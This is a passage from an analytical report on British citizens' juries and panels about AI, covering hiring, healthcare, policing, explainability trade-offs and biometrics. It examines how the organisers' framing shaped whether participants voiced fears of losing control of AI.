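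It is also hard to tell how many jurors changed their minds. Balaram and colleagues had planned to survey the jurors about the discussion's effect, but the final report gives no survey results. The evidence is the organisers' impression that some people felt calmer. Some may have, but others may have just stopped asking questions once they had heard the official answer.

### Hiring, hospitals and the police

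According to the RSA, jurors' concerns became clearer and more practical when the discussion moved from the technology in general to particular uses. The RSA invited specialists to present three such uses.

An employment lawyer described software that screens job applications, including HireVue, which assessed candidates' faces and voices in video interviews. Jurors distrusted HireVue and asked who decided what a "top performer" was, and whether software trained at a company run mostly by white men would favour other white men. They were more open to letting software help decide pay rises and promotions. One woman preferred this to leaving the decision to her employer, who she believed was discriminating against her because of her age. The lawyer pointed out that software used to help choose whom to promote could also indicate whom to dismiss. Jurors wanted to know the criteria, get useful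 feedback if they were rejected, and have an outside body set and enforce the rules.

Jurors were much keener on AI in healthcare. They already trusted the National Health Service (NHS), knew it was short of money, and were impressed by InnerEye, a program that marks out anatomy on scans to help doctors find and treat tumours. They worried more about where their data might end up, for example with an insurer that could use it to reject a claim.

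In October the RSA tested this goodwill with an imaginary system that predicted whether a patient would benefit from a treatment. Jurors were less comfortable with it because it might lead to some patients being refused treatment. They generally valued accuracy over explanation when lives were at stake, but insisted that a person oversee the decision and that someone capable of empathy deliver it, preferably face to face.

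On policing, jurors questioned two people involved with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool used in Durham. It used 34 pieces of information to sort people under arrest into three groups by their risk of reoffending. Those at moderate risk could join a programme that might spare them a conviction. Jurors were concerned about the tool's use of postcodes and its 62% accuracy, and asked whether custody sergeants could overrule it. The experts repeatedly assured them that the tool only supported the sergeant's decision.

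Facial recognition worried them more, mainly because they thought the police were institutionally racist and would use it in a racist way. "It's not the system that's biased, it's the people operating the system," said one juror, who was talking about the police's decision to use it at the Notting Hill carnival. (The executive summary prints the same remark twice, once under policing and once under the NHS, where it makes little sense.)

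The young people in the workshops had similar concerns, often based on their own experience of being stopped and searched. Several thought the police should not use facial recognition unless it was perfect. A couple suggested that a perfectly accurate system might be fairer than officers, since it would screen everyone. Others replied that a biased institution would use even an accurate system unfairly, and one pointed out that "it matters who is on the database to begin with".

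One disadvantage the jurors listed was that corrupt governments could use automated decisions to control or manipulate their populations. Like the fear of obedient machines in the Royal Society's dialogue, this concern reflected distrust of the people in control.

Jurors also doubted the assurance that a human would always decide. One said, "It's not informing; it's making decisions for you," and added that people are lazy. Others feared that decision-makers would lose their skills and assume the computer was right. These worries were about everyday control, and nobody quoted in the report raised the possibility that society could become unable to take decision-making back from computers.

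### Bringing the talk back from jobs

Facilitators had more trouble managing discussion of unemployment than of killer robots. Some jurors needed reminders of the question on the wall and constant reassurance that automated systems were there to support people at work. The RSA suggests that future organisers consider holding a separate session on jobs early on, so that the subject doesn't dominate later sessions.

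The jurors had good reason to think jobs were relevant. The employment lawyer had asked them about people whose work machines might take over, and whether society wanted that. Matthew Taylor, then the RSA's chief executive, wrote in the report's foreword that most employees expected technological change to make their working lives worse. It is also reasonable to consider whether a system will put people out of work when deciding if its use is appropriate.

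Despite the steering, the jury's full list of conditions includes policies to protect people against unemployment caused by automated decisions. The questions about losing control of AI led to no such condition, even though the report does not describe facilitators steering jurors away from them. Jurors may have cared more about jobs, which came up in session after session. Jobs were also easier to turn into a condition for using a hiring system, while a juror who had accepted that general AI was decades away had no obvious condition to propose.

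### From questions to conditions

According to Involve, the jurors had drawn up a set of conditions by the end of the June session. They spent most of the October day on explanations, with the Alan Turing Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office. The Office held its own juries on explanations the following February and March. The RSA's report gives the full list of conditions in its fourth chapter and seven points in its executive summary. The conditions cover most, but not all, of the subjects in the 13 questions.

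| Subject of question | Full list | Seven-point summary |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Diverse, unbiased data; organisations collect no more than they need | Kept |
| Security | Protection against hacking; only anonymised data shared | Anonymised data kept |
| Jobs | Policies to protect against unemployment | Dropped |
| Everyday control | A trained person who can weigh other factors; explanations; a right of appeal; a back-up in case of malfunction | Explanations and appeals kept |
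| General AI | No condition | No condition |
| Loss of control | No condition | No condition |

Both versions also call for independent audits. The demand for a back-up system comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it is about a system that malfunctions or that people use badly, and it depends on someone being able to switch to the alternative. The demand for a human decision-maker is similarly limited, because letting a doctor ignore a program's advice about one patient doesn't give anyone a way to stop an AI system that is acting by itself.

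The jurors also recommended 16 questions that other citizens should ask about automated decisions. One of them, "Will expertise of AI become more varied in the future?", almost certainly survived from the early questions, when a juror who had heard Montgomery describe AI as expert at one thing asked whether that would change. By this stage it was only about what AI might be able to do, and it did not mention the Terminator or keeping control.

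Even this question, about AI's expertise, is missing from the executive summary, which reprints the other 15 with small changes in wording. The RSA doesn't explain why. The question may simply have been hard to place among the summary's technical, accountability and societal headings. But anyone who read only the summary would see the Terminator question near the beginning and nothing in the jury's conclusions that followed from it.

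The RSA's press release for the report did mention losing control, but in another sense. In it, Singh warned of a future in which "regulators lose control of these systems" without public consent. The rest of the statement is about opaque decisions in public services, work and healthcare, so Singh seems to have meant that regulation might fail to keep up. Singh was also an organiser commenting a year after the jury had finished, so the remark isn't evidence of what jurors feared.

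### The RSA on its own design

In the closing chapter, the RSA identifies three features of the jury that may have influenced the discussion. First, jurors did most of their learning in one intensive weekend, with further sessions weeks and months later. The RSA suggests that future organisers consider whether this is the best timetable for such a complex subject. Second, the RSA used a market research company to find jurors, and other companies recruit differently. Third, the RSA's own team summarised the discussions, though jurors could have kept their own records.

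Kennedy and colleagues quote the remark about top-down framing and date it to 2018. It appears in slightly different words in this chapter's table comparing methods, which adds that a jury may miss the questions that matter most to participants. The RSA makes the point about juries in general, but doesn't apply it to its own choice of automated decisions as a subject or ask whether jurors would have chosen that subject themselves.

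The chapter also doesn't mention the briefing on general AI, the demonstrations or the question on the wall as possible influences. Elsewhere in the report, the RSA describes all three, mostly as things that worked well, and with good reason, since they helped jurors answer the question it had set. But they also made it harder to find out what jurors feared about AI, because they calmed some fears and cut short the discussion of others.

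Jurors could correct the RSA's summaries, and might have objected if one had left out an important worry. But they did not get to check the account of the June session until more than four months later, at the start of a day devoted to explaining automated decisions.

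## The Information Commissioner's juries on explaining AI decisions, 2019

The ICO discussed explanations with the RSA's jurors in October 2018. It then asked two juries of its own whether AI systems should explain their decisions even when this made the systems less accurate. The Coventry jury sat from 18 to 22 February 2019 and the Manchester jury from 25 February to 1 March.

The juries were part of Project ExplAIn, in which the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, were preparing guidance for organisations on explaining AI decisions to the people affected. The government asked for this guidance in April 2018, according to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019). It was unclear whether the law required organisations to explain such decisions. A recital, or explanatory passage, in the EU's data protection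 regulation mentions a right to have a fully automated decision explained, but recitals are not binding.

The ICO shared the cost with a patient safety research centre in Manchester, which was studying public attitudes to AI in healthcare. Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a social enterprise, designed and ran the juries with the Jefferson Center, which supplied the two facilitators.

Jurors volunteered, although the Jefferson Center describes the recruitment as random selection. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that 451 people answered adverts, mostly on a job website, and the organisers chose 36 who roughly matched the English population. The organisers also tried to match the public's views on automation, using a question from the RSA's 2018 survey. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 were uncomfortable with fully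 automating more decisions as systems improved. Each juror received £500 for the week.

### Three systems and four decisions

Over the first two days, jurors heard from four expert witnesses. Sofia Olhede, a statistician, introduced the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and Rhiannon Webster, a lawyer, covered data protection. Andre Freitas, a computer scientist, then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, argued for explanations.

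On the third and fourth days jurors considered four decisions that an AI system might make:

- whether a patient has had a stroke, and of what kind
- which patients waiting for a kidney are least likely to reject it, and so should have priority
- which job applicants to interview
- which people accused of minor crimes to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution

For each decision, the jurors chose between the same three imaginary systems. System A followed rules written by human experts, so anyone could trace its reasoning, but it was right only 75% of the time. System B used an older kind of machine learning called a random forest. It was right 85% of the time, the same as a human expert, and could list the factors that mattered but not explain how they mattered. System C was a deep neural network, a complex model that learns from a large amount of data. It was right 95% of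 the time but gave no explanation.

System A would get 25 out of 100 patients wrong, and System C five. The organisers picked these figures to give jurors a clear choice and did not claim that real systems performed this way.

| Jurors' votes (of 36) | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A: 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
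| System C: 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Thought an explanation very or fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B. Both groups had heard the same evidence, so a gap that wide is a reason not to treat the recruitment result as the settled view of the public.

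### Why patients could wait for an explanation and applicants could not

In the medical scenarios, jurors wanted the right answer quickly. They thought doctors could explain things later, and that an explanation would be of limited use because patients could not change the medical facts behind the decision. A group in Coventry compared getting a kidney to winning a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." The comparison works for a patient who gets the kidney, but a patient who is ranked as high risk and keeps waiting has more reason to ask how the system produced that ranking.

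Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they did not believe there was always one best person for a job. They wanted rejected applicants to learn what to improve. They argued most passionately about criminal justice, where they wanted explanations so that people could challenge a decision, understand what they needed to change and check for bias. Some doubted a machine could judge the matter at all. One wrote that they didn't think "something as abstract as potential to reoffend can be discerned by AI".

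According to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, no juror concluded that AI decisions need to be explained in every context, and most thought an explanation mattered less where a human would not normally give one. Hubbard (2019), writing for the ICO, made this the headline finding of *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*.

The choice of witnesses may partly explain the difference between the medical scenarios and the others. As van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge, the medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association, while the others were recruiters and criminal justice professionals. Jurors did not hear from any rejected job applicants or anyone who had been arrested. But such people would probably have argued more strongly for explanations, so their absence can't easily account for jurors wanting explanations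 in exactly those two scenarios.

### The risks jurors named

The reasons that jurors gave for their votes contain a fairly full list of what can go wrong with an automated decision.

| Risk | Scenario | How jurors put it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Kidney | A bad match wastes a kidney that could have helped someone else |
| Bias | Kidney | The data favours people who were already well, which could widen health inequalities |
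| Bias | Recruitment | Past prejudice may shape the factors that the system assesses |
| Over-reliance | Stroke | Doctors would stop trusting themselves and sometimes follow wrong advice |
| Nobody accountable | Stroke | "who is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong with fatal consequences?" |
| No means of challenge | Kidney | "There is no recourse when something goes wrong" |
| No way to correct the system | Stroke | People can't question System C, so they can't improve its results |
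| Lost trust | Recruitment and criminal justice | Without an explanation, nobody can show that the decision was unbiased |
| Lost human contact | Criminal justice | An officer can take feelings and remorse into account |

Jurors worried about bias in every scenario except stroke. Some pointed out that human decisions are often biased too, and one voted for System C in the criminal justice scenario because it would remove the prejudices of individual police officers.

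These worries concern everyday control, or the quality of decisions about particular people. Over-reliance is the closest to passive loss of control, but jurors were talking only about doctors losing their skills. A Manchester group comparing ways to shortlist job applicants liked System B because it would work "without developing unknowable deep learning iterations". The group's point was that System B treated past applicants fairly, although the phrase sounds like unease about machines that nobody understands.

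### A choice between systems that work

All three systems did what their owners wanted. They made mistakes at a known, constant rate, and each mistake affected one patient, applicant or suspect. A person who fears losing control of AI may distrust an opaque system because good results so far don't guarantee good behaviour later. The scenarios removed that doubt by presenting System C's 95% accuracy as a fact. They also made the least explainable system the most reliable, so anyone uneasy about it could reject it only by accepting more wrong diagnoses.

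Jurors could not vote to leave the decision to a person either, so in every scenario each of the 36 voted for one of the three systems. The medical results may therefore overstate their support for automation. At the start of the week, 23 jurors were uncomfortable with greater use of full automation, yet 31 of the 36 chose System C for stroke, so at least 18 of those 23 must have chosen it. Some may have changed their minds during the week. Others may still have preferred a doctor and chosen the system least likely to lead to the patient's death.

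A vote for System A is ambiguous in the same way. It was the only system that did not use machine learning, so a juror might have chosen it because they distrusted machine learning altogether. The organisers would have counted that as a vote for explanation.

Discussion was more open on the last day, when jurors talked about explanations in general and suggested what else could build confidence in AI decisions. But asking this also assumed that more confidence would be good. About 40% of the suggestions involved education or raising awareness, on topics such as how the systems work, their main benefits and common misconceptions. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute warned that such campaigns could make AI decisions seem normal and overstate their benefits, making people less likely to question the decisions.

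### The ICO's doubts about its own briefing

An independent panel of three checked all the jury materials for bias towards either accuracy or explanation, and the researchers who analysed the jurors' reasoning had no part in designing or running the juries. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute still concede that they arguably overemphasised the accuracy of some of the systems and left out information about robustness, or how well a system copes when conditions change. They did this to keep things simple, to make the systems clearly different, and to test opinion on very accurate but opaque AI, which they expected to become more common. They accept that this may have led jurors to trust the systems' accuracy more and think less about what explanations are for.

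They also admit that the wording of the questions may have encouraged jurors to imagine themselves among the majority who get a correct decision. At roundtables that the ICO and the Institute held with industry in March 2019, some participants wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had pictured themselves getting the wrong diagnosis. The lottery remark suggests this was a fair question.

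The witnesses also had some influence on the votes. One Coventry juror decided that an explanation was unnecessary because, according to the evidence, most people who have had a stroke don't ask how doctors diagnosed it.

Jurors considered more than accuracy. System C was 95% accurate in all four scenarios, but it received 33 votes in the kidney scenario and only eight in the criminal justice one. The briefing probably made jurors more trusting in general without determining how they compared one use with another. No jury heard a version that described the systems' weaknesses, so the size of this effect is unknown. The agreement between Coventry and Manchester doesn't help measure it, because both juries had the same materials.

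Some experts also question whether accuracy and explanations conflict, because they think developers can explain highly accurate systems if they make the effort. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge this view, but thought jurors needed a clear choice between accuracy and explanations. At the roundtable for senior executives, some participants said that companies used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacle was cost. van der Veer and colleagues note that simple models sometimes do as well as complex ones, in which case there is no trade-off. They nevertheless conclude that a legal right to an explanation in all circumstances might not be in citizens' best interests. The votes support different rules for different uses, but they are weaker evidence against a general right, since jurors gave up explanations for a gain in accuracy that the organisers had invented.

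### "The robots might take over"

Neither the interim report nor the main text of the journal article mentions machines escaping control, general AI or human extinction. But at least some jurors had thought about machines escaping control. HERC recalls in its account of the project that jurors initially felt that AI was putting people out of work, that it was open to hacking, and that "the robots might take over".

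In the Royal Society's dialogue, "taking over" usually referred to jobs or everyday activities. HERC lists unemployment separately, so here the phrase most naturally means that machines would end up in charge, which is a worry about loss of control. HERC mentions this worry only briefly and secondhand, and doesn't say who raised it or how many jurors shared it. The four researchers it names all co-wrote the journal article, so the account probably comes from people who knew the juries well.

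HERC does not say when jurors mentioned robots, so it is unclear whether they or the organisers raised the subject first. On the first afternoon, the programme had a session on "current perceptions of AI", followed by a BBC documentary, *The Joy of AI*. If jurors mentioned robots in that session, which would fit HERC's word "initially", they raised the risk themselves. If they mentioned them after the film, the organisers may have raised it first. The first is more likely, since the fear was already familiar. One Coventry juror told the Jefferson Center that before the jury they had thought of AI as "something in films".

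The film gave jurors a reason to stop worrying about AI. Its producer, Wingspan Productions, describes *The Joy of AI* as an optimistic look at machines that can outperform the human mind, "and why we shouldn't let this spook us". The synopsis quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst, then adds that the average toddler is still smarter than any computer. When the film came out, Science Focus introduced an interview with its presenter, Jim Al-Khalili, as explaining why people probably shouldn't fear AI "destroying humanity". The toddler comparison had the same weakness as the RSA's demonstrations, because it covered only what computers could do at the time.

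HERC attributes the change of mood to jurors realising that AI was already in use. One juror worked in banking and knew about automated loan decisions, and others talked about dating apps. They then turned to benefits such as more leisure and fewer human errors. Familiar uses may well have made AI less frightening, but they are not evidence about whether robots might take over. Another juror learned during the week how fast the technology was developing, which could just as easily have been a reason to worry more.

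After mentioning the robots, HERC asks what will happen if AI that nobody can explain starts going wrong, and "would we even know?" It is unclear whether these are the jurors' words or the writer's. The questions imply that people need to understand a system to notice that it is no longer doing what they want, a reason for wanting explanations that was missing from all four scenarios.

The worry about robots from the first afternoon was unlikely to appear in the journal article, because van der Veer and colleagues analysed the jurors' reasons scenario by scenario, and the scenarios were about strokes, kidneys, recruitment and crime. The jurors also wrote reports in their own words. According to the article, the themes of these reports closely matched those the researchers found.

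## The Citizens' Biometrics Council, 2020–2023

In 2019, before it set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a moratorium on facial recognition until the legal and ethical conditions for responsible use were in place. YouGov then surveyed 4,109 adults for the Institute, and 55% wanted the government to restrict police use of the technology to specific circumstances. The Institute created the Council to find out what people would want once they knew more, and why. According to Participedia, the Institute is funded by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. The engagement company Hopkins Van Mil ran the workshops.

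Biometric technologies, which often use AI, identify people from data about their bodies, such as their face, voice, fingerprints or way of walking. Some are also designed to infer a person's gender or emotions.

According to *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021), a market research agency looked for 60 people in and around Bristol and Manchester. It selected them for a mix of ages, ethnicities, disabilities, incomes and attitudes to data, and the organisers paid them for each workshop. The two groups met separately, and each was due to meet for three weekends between February and April 2020. Bristol had finished two weekends and Manchester one when the UK went into lockdown. The remaining workshops took place on Zoom in September and October. By then some members had dropped out and the organisers had recruited a few others, leaving 50 people. The workshops lasted about 60 hours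 in total.

### A question the members rewrote

The Institute wanted to know the public's "expectations, conditions for trustworthiness and red lines", and turned this into a question for the Council. Members told the organisers that it was too complicated and was at least two questions. *What is or isn't OK when it comes to biometrics?* (Peppin, 2020) reports that one member suggested the simpler version the Council used: what is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometrics?

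This gave members more say over their task than the RSA's or the ICO's jurors had. The new wording let people reject a technology outright and didn't specify which risk to weigh. But the subject was still biometrics, and the question, like the RSA's, was based on the assumption that a user could decide to stop.

On the first weekend, members looked at case studies of online fraud detection, police facial recognition and cameras that estimate a shopper's age. They also discussed three fictional scenarios: a gym that let people in by recognising their faces, a bank that used fingerprints, and an airport that analysed how passengers walked. Over the whole process, they heard from 14 speakers, including the Metropolitan Police, the ICO, the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the biometric technology developers Yoti and Digital Barriers, and the former commissioners for biometrics and surveillance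 cameras.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How to make a Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021) argues that neutral briefing materials were unrealistic, because anyone who summarises evidence also interprets it. The organisers instead aimed for a spread of opposing views, with advice from an oversight group, and let members question everything. Three of the six organisations in that group (the ICO, Yoti and the Metropolitan Police) also supplied speakers, which may have balanced the Institute's own scepticism about facial recognition.

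### What members heard and what they brought

The Council's discussions covered five main risks, along with a sixth, exclusion, which came up mostly through members' own health problems.

| Risk | In the briefing | From members' own lives |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Police facial recognition and the watchlists it uses | One thought that going to Extinction Rebellion protests in London might be enough to get them watched |
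| Bias and discrimination | Research showing that many systems are less accurate for Black and Asian people | A young Black man expected technology to reinforce the stigma that already got people like him stopped |
| Misuse of data | A session on data privacy; talks by the ICO and companies | Gyms with a poor reputation for data security; supermarket loyalty cards |
| Lack of consent | A talk on data law; nothing more specific is on record | Facebook recognised their faces without asking, while every website asked about cookies |
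| Weak oversight | Evidence that several bodies share responsibility and leave gaps | Police abuse of stop and search |
| Exclusion | Nothing specific is on record | A member with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, could not get a phone to read their fingerprint |

Readers can rarely tell who raised a risk first. Peppin quotes from transcripts, so the wording is more reliable than in the RSA's summaries, but the quotes have no dates or names. The best evidence would have come from the opening session, when each member showed the others a picture, cutting or webpage about biometrics before any speaker had talked. Peppin's account of that weekend doesn't list what they brought, but it mentions members whose children paid for school meals by fingerprint and whose banks were introducing voice recognition.

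The risk of bias is particularly hard to attribute to either participants or organisers. Before the Council met, the Ada Lovelace Institute held "Community Voices" workshops with people from ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQI people, partly to decide what the Council should discuss. The Institute's *Making visible the invisible* (2020) quotes someone in Bristol who feared "the police misidentifying certain people", and a trans person in Brighton who said that an airport scanner would reveal that they were trans whether they liked it or not. Some of the Council's briefing material may therefore have started as participants' experience. But the Institute had invited these groups because earlier research suggested that biometrics affected them disproportionately, so it had identified the risk before they raised it.

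The risk of weak oversight came much more clearly from the organisers. The ICO and both former commissioners had already argued publicly that the law was out of date, and all of them addressed the Council. One member found it remarkable that "everyone, without fail, that we've spoken to and heard from" thought the matter needed sorting out. Given this agreement among the witnesses, members were unlikely to conclude that existing rules were good enough.

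The news also influenced which risks members discussed. Much of the discussion took place during the Black Lives Matter protests, and the LGBTQI group pointed out that the Council had talked more about racism than about prejudice against gay and transgender people. The pandemic led members to discuss contact tracing and immunity passports, which the organisers hadn't planned.

### Prison sentences and a Biometrics Act

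The Council produced about 30 recommendations, which Peppin prints in the members' own words with light edits. Small groups wrote them separately and nobody asked the full Council to agree on them, so they don't always match. In one, members ask for 99% accuracy in police systems and at least 95% elsewhere, while in another they insist on 100%.

Members wanted a new law, which one group called the Biometrics Act, with penalties that could include prison. They wanted a single independent body that could license uses of biometrics, an ethics committee of people from across society, and a "Biometrics Officer" in every company that used the technology. They also said companies should ask people to opt in, explain in simple language what data they hold and for how long, and destroy the data when a customer leaves. Members accepted exceptions to consent for health emergencies and national security.

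One recommendation was that biometric technologies should not be rolled out on a large scale until laws were in place. The Institute had called for a similar moratorium in 2019 and chose the speakers and materials, so it may have influenced this recommendation. But members did not simply adopt a campaigner's position. They rejected sweeping bans and saw the point of using facial recognition against crime. Some were relaxed about losing privacy, and one complained that people talk a lot about individual rights when "it's not always about you".

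The remedies members proposed were all directed at people and organisations. Even their demand for human oversight was about correcting mistakes. When the system misidentified someone, they wanted trained staff who could kindly explain what had gone wrong.

### Who controls whom

When members talked about control, they usually meant an institution controlling people, or people controlling what institutions do. One recommendation begins "It is not ok when biometrics are used for social control", then covers immunity passports and government knowledge of people's health. Another member saw great promise in the technology but wanted people to consider "how we control it and who has access to the data". Peppin quotes this remark in a passage on data protection, and its second half shows that the speaker was thinking about who could access the data, although "how we control it" could be read on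 its own as a warning about AI in general.

No one quoted in the 2021 report describes a technology escaping human control. The word "extinction" appears only in the name of Extinction Rebellion.

This is weak evidence that members weren't worried about such things. A facial recognition system compares a face with a list and reports a match, and a police officer or security guard decides what to do next. People discussing such a system naturally ask who wrote the list and what the officer will do, but have little reason to ask whether the system might resist being switched off. The RSA's jurors had asked about the Terminator during a general introduction to AI and machine learning, and Peppin describes nothing that gave the Council a similar opportunity to raise the subject.

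Some speakers asked the members to imagine biometric systems that never made a mistake, which would be more powerful tools for surveillance. Peppin reports that this made little difference, because members thought accurate systems needed safeguards too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *No green lights, no red lines* (2020) combines the Council's early sessions with the Community Voices workshops and a separate deliberation on COVID-19 technologies. It reports that participants feared perfectly accurate systems could be used to target immigrants, homeless people, religious minorities or LGBTQI people. A Londoner in the Royal Society's dialogue had a similar fear that obedient robots would be more dangerous the better they worked.

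### Sleepwalking and the boiled frog

Some of the members' fears were about society as a whole and the distant future. They mentioned "big brother" and police states, and asked more than once who watches the watchers. They also thought that people who get used to harmless uses, such as unlocking their phones with their faces, may be less likely to object to worse ones, such as the police scanning crowds.

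A Brighton participant in the Community Voices workshops said that people adjust their behaviour when they are on camera, and "you stop being as wild, or as wonderful" as you might have been. This far-reaching loss of freedom can happen without any arrests, and when the cameras do exactly what the people who installed them intended.

Two remarks are harder to assign to a particular risk. In February 2020 a member in Bristol said they were "a bit fearful that we are sleepwalking into certain things as a society". Another compared the public to a frog in slowly heated water and asked what would happen if, in 20 years' time, "people don't realise what's happened until it's too late". Peppin ends the main text of the report with this question.

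The frog comparison comes closest to passive loss of control. The change is slow, nobody notices it, and "too late" suggests that nobody can reverse it. But the member doesn't say what will have happened. In a council on biometrics, the member most likely meant that surveillance will have become normal, with governments and companies firmly in control of it. Peppin doesn't report what came just before the remark, so it is best left as unclear. The "perceived inevitability" of some biometric technologies is also unclear, because Peppin lists it among the topics members considered but doesn't quote anyone on it.

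### Reconvened for the regulator

The Institute brought some members back online in January 2022 to check the draft recommendations for its policy report. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Countermeasures*, published that summer, quotes one of them asking why anyone needed such technologies and concluding, "It's all about control." Another said that "we don't want to turn out to be like robots, and rely on biometrics". The robots here are people who have given up some of their humanity, and the same member went straight on to human rights. (The dates may not be exact, since *Countermeasures* also assigns to January 2022 a remark about voice recognition that Peppin had published in 2021.)

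A larger meeting followed in November 2022, when the ICO wanted comments on its planned new guidance on biometric data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) describes three evening workshops on Zoom, which lasted a little over five hours in total. Thirty of the original members were each paid £130 to take part. They were probably among the keenest, as 32 people had volunteered within 48 hours.

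The organisers wanted to find out whether members' views of biometrics had changed, what they thought of the ICO's proposals, whether the proposals met their earlier recommendations, and which of their concerns the ICO had no power to deal with. ICO staff gave talks on their powers, the draft guidance and their work on future technologies. Members could also read a handbook and case studies online.

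Most of the earlier risks came up again. Members welcomed the sections of the guidance on fairness, consent and transparency, and several felt reassured. Others doubted that consent meant much when refusing meant a longer queue at the bank or when, as on one cruise, there was no alternative. Disabled members again asked whether the technology would exclude them.

The members' doubts about oversight had become more specific. In 2020 they had asked for a regulator with strong powers, and now they were not sure that the ICO was one. One member called it "pretty toothless", and others thought a fine of a few million pounds would mean nothing to someone like Elon Musk. In a poll, 25 out of 29 said that specific rules mattered more than general guidance. They said this to the ICO's own staff, which suggests that their praise for other parts of the guidance was sincere.

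The 2023 report also has sections on subjects that had none in 2021. Members worried that a British regulator might struggle to reach companies based abroad, and about the differences between kinds of biometric data, such as DNA and thumbprints. They also worried about children, at least partly because the organisers had shown them a video of pupils whose attention was monitored in class and reported to their parents. "I think that's just control," said one member. Another worried that biometrics would go so far "that we're going to have robots instead of children". In a discussion of monitored classrooms, this more likely refers to children trained to behave like machines than to machines replacing people. Police surveillance, a major theme in 2020, got much less attention, probably because the ICO's guidance was for organisations in general.

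Members were also uneasy about how fast the technology was changing, and worried that laws would fail to keep up as biometrics became more intrusive. When asked whether rules should deal with present uses or be future-proofed, 17 chose future-proofing and 12 chose present uses. One asked whether anybody really knew what would happen in the next two years, let alone five. Again, nobody quoted suggested that the systems themselves might get out of control. The last workshop was on 17 November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

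Members doubted that the ICO had the staff to inspect the growing number of organisations using biometric data, and one person called it "a hell of a task to try and control this". Several wanted a public register or a licence that companies would need before using biometric data, because the ICO seemed to act only after someone had broken the law. By then the harm is often hard to undo, since a person can't replace a stolen retinal scan as they would a stolen password.

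The report came out on 18 August 2023 alongside the ICO's draft guidance, which was open for comment until 20 October. The members mainly demanded a new law, which only the government and Parliament could deliver. In May 2025 the UK still relied on a patchwork of legislation, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*.

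## The People's Panel on AI at the 2023 safety summit

The UK government invited about 100 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society to the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the summit would focus on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. It would give most attention to misuse, such as AI helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and to loss of control. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other national and international processes.

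The AI Fringe, a separate programme of public events, ran from 30 October to 3 November in London and elsewhere. *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a report published the following February, gives the programme's purpose as widening the discussion beyond the summit's focus on frontier AI. Connected by Data (2024) says the original aim was to discuss AI's current effects on society, "rather than purely existential harms".

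Connected by Data set up the People's Panel on AI so that a few members of the public could follow both events and respond to them. It thought the public had been left out. With the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, it coordinated an open letter from more than 100 signatories asking for communities, civil society and workers to be included, as Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) recounts. Tim Davies, its research and practice director, complained that the government's official preparations had involved few, if any, direct discussions with the public. (The panel is not the same as the People's Panel for AI in Greater Manchester, which Manchester Metropolitan University began in 2022 to involve marginalised groups.)

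### Twelve people, six weeks

The Sortition Foundation, which selects people for public deliberations by lottery, wrote to people who had signed up to hear about such events, and more than 490 were interested. According to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023), the foundation randomly selected 12 of them, balancing the group by gender, age, ethnicity, region and experience of AI. They were aged 22 to 70. Some could confidently explain how AI works, and others had never thought about it. All 12 joined an introductory call, but the AI Fringe's list of members has 11 names.

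Hopkins Van Mil, which had run the Citizens' Biometrics Council's workshops, facilitated the panel. Mozilla Foundation was the main funder, alongside a Cambridge research programme on AI and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public. The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation. The project took six weeks from design to delivery, and Connected by Data reports that Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had worried that this was too fast for proper deliberation. She later decided it had worked and began trying to use "lightning deliberation" elsewhere.

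The advisory group included a director of Milltown Partners, the firm that ran the Fringe, so the firm was advising a panel that would assess its own event. Members still criticised the event, but the firm's role is one reason to look closely at which sessions they attended.

The panel's question was much more open than those of the earlier juries. *People's Panel on AI* (Davies, 2023), the page announcing the panel's verdict, asks what priorities members of the public had for the future governance of AI after following the two events and talking to experts. The question did not limit the panel to one technology or to systems that somebody had chosen to use, so a member could have made loss of control the first priority without straying from the task.

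### Fears on the first call

The panel met on Zoom for two hours on 25 October, six days before it gathered in London. The organisers asked members which issues they were already thinking about. Davies lists healthcare, social media algorithms, manipulated information, jobs, reliance on AI, and safety. Under safety, the bulletin includes the questions "How safe is AI? Can it get into the wrong hands?" The second question is about misuse, and members seem to have raised it themselves.

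The question about reliance is harder to classify. Members wondered whether AI was just a tool and what would happen when people relied on it every day. They could have meant losing everyday skills, or something closer to passive loss of control.

Each member also chose a word to describe how they felt about AI. The words included "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation", as well as "curious", "intrigued" and "potential". In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies recall that fear was the main emotion at the start. They blame the way people talk about AI as brand new and too complex for outsiders to question, but they don't quote any member saying what frightened them.

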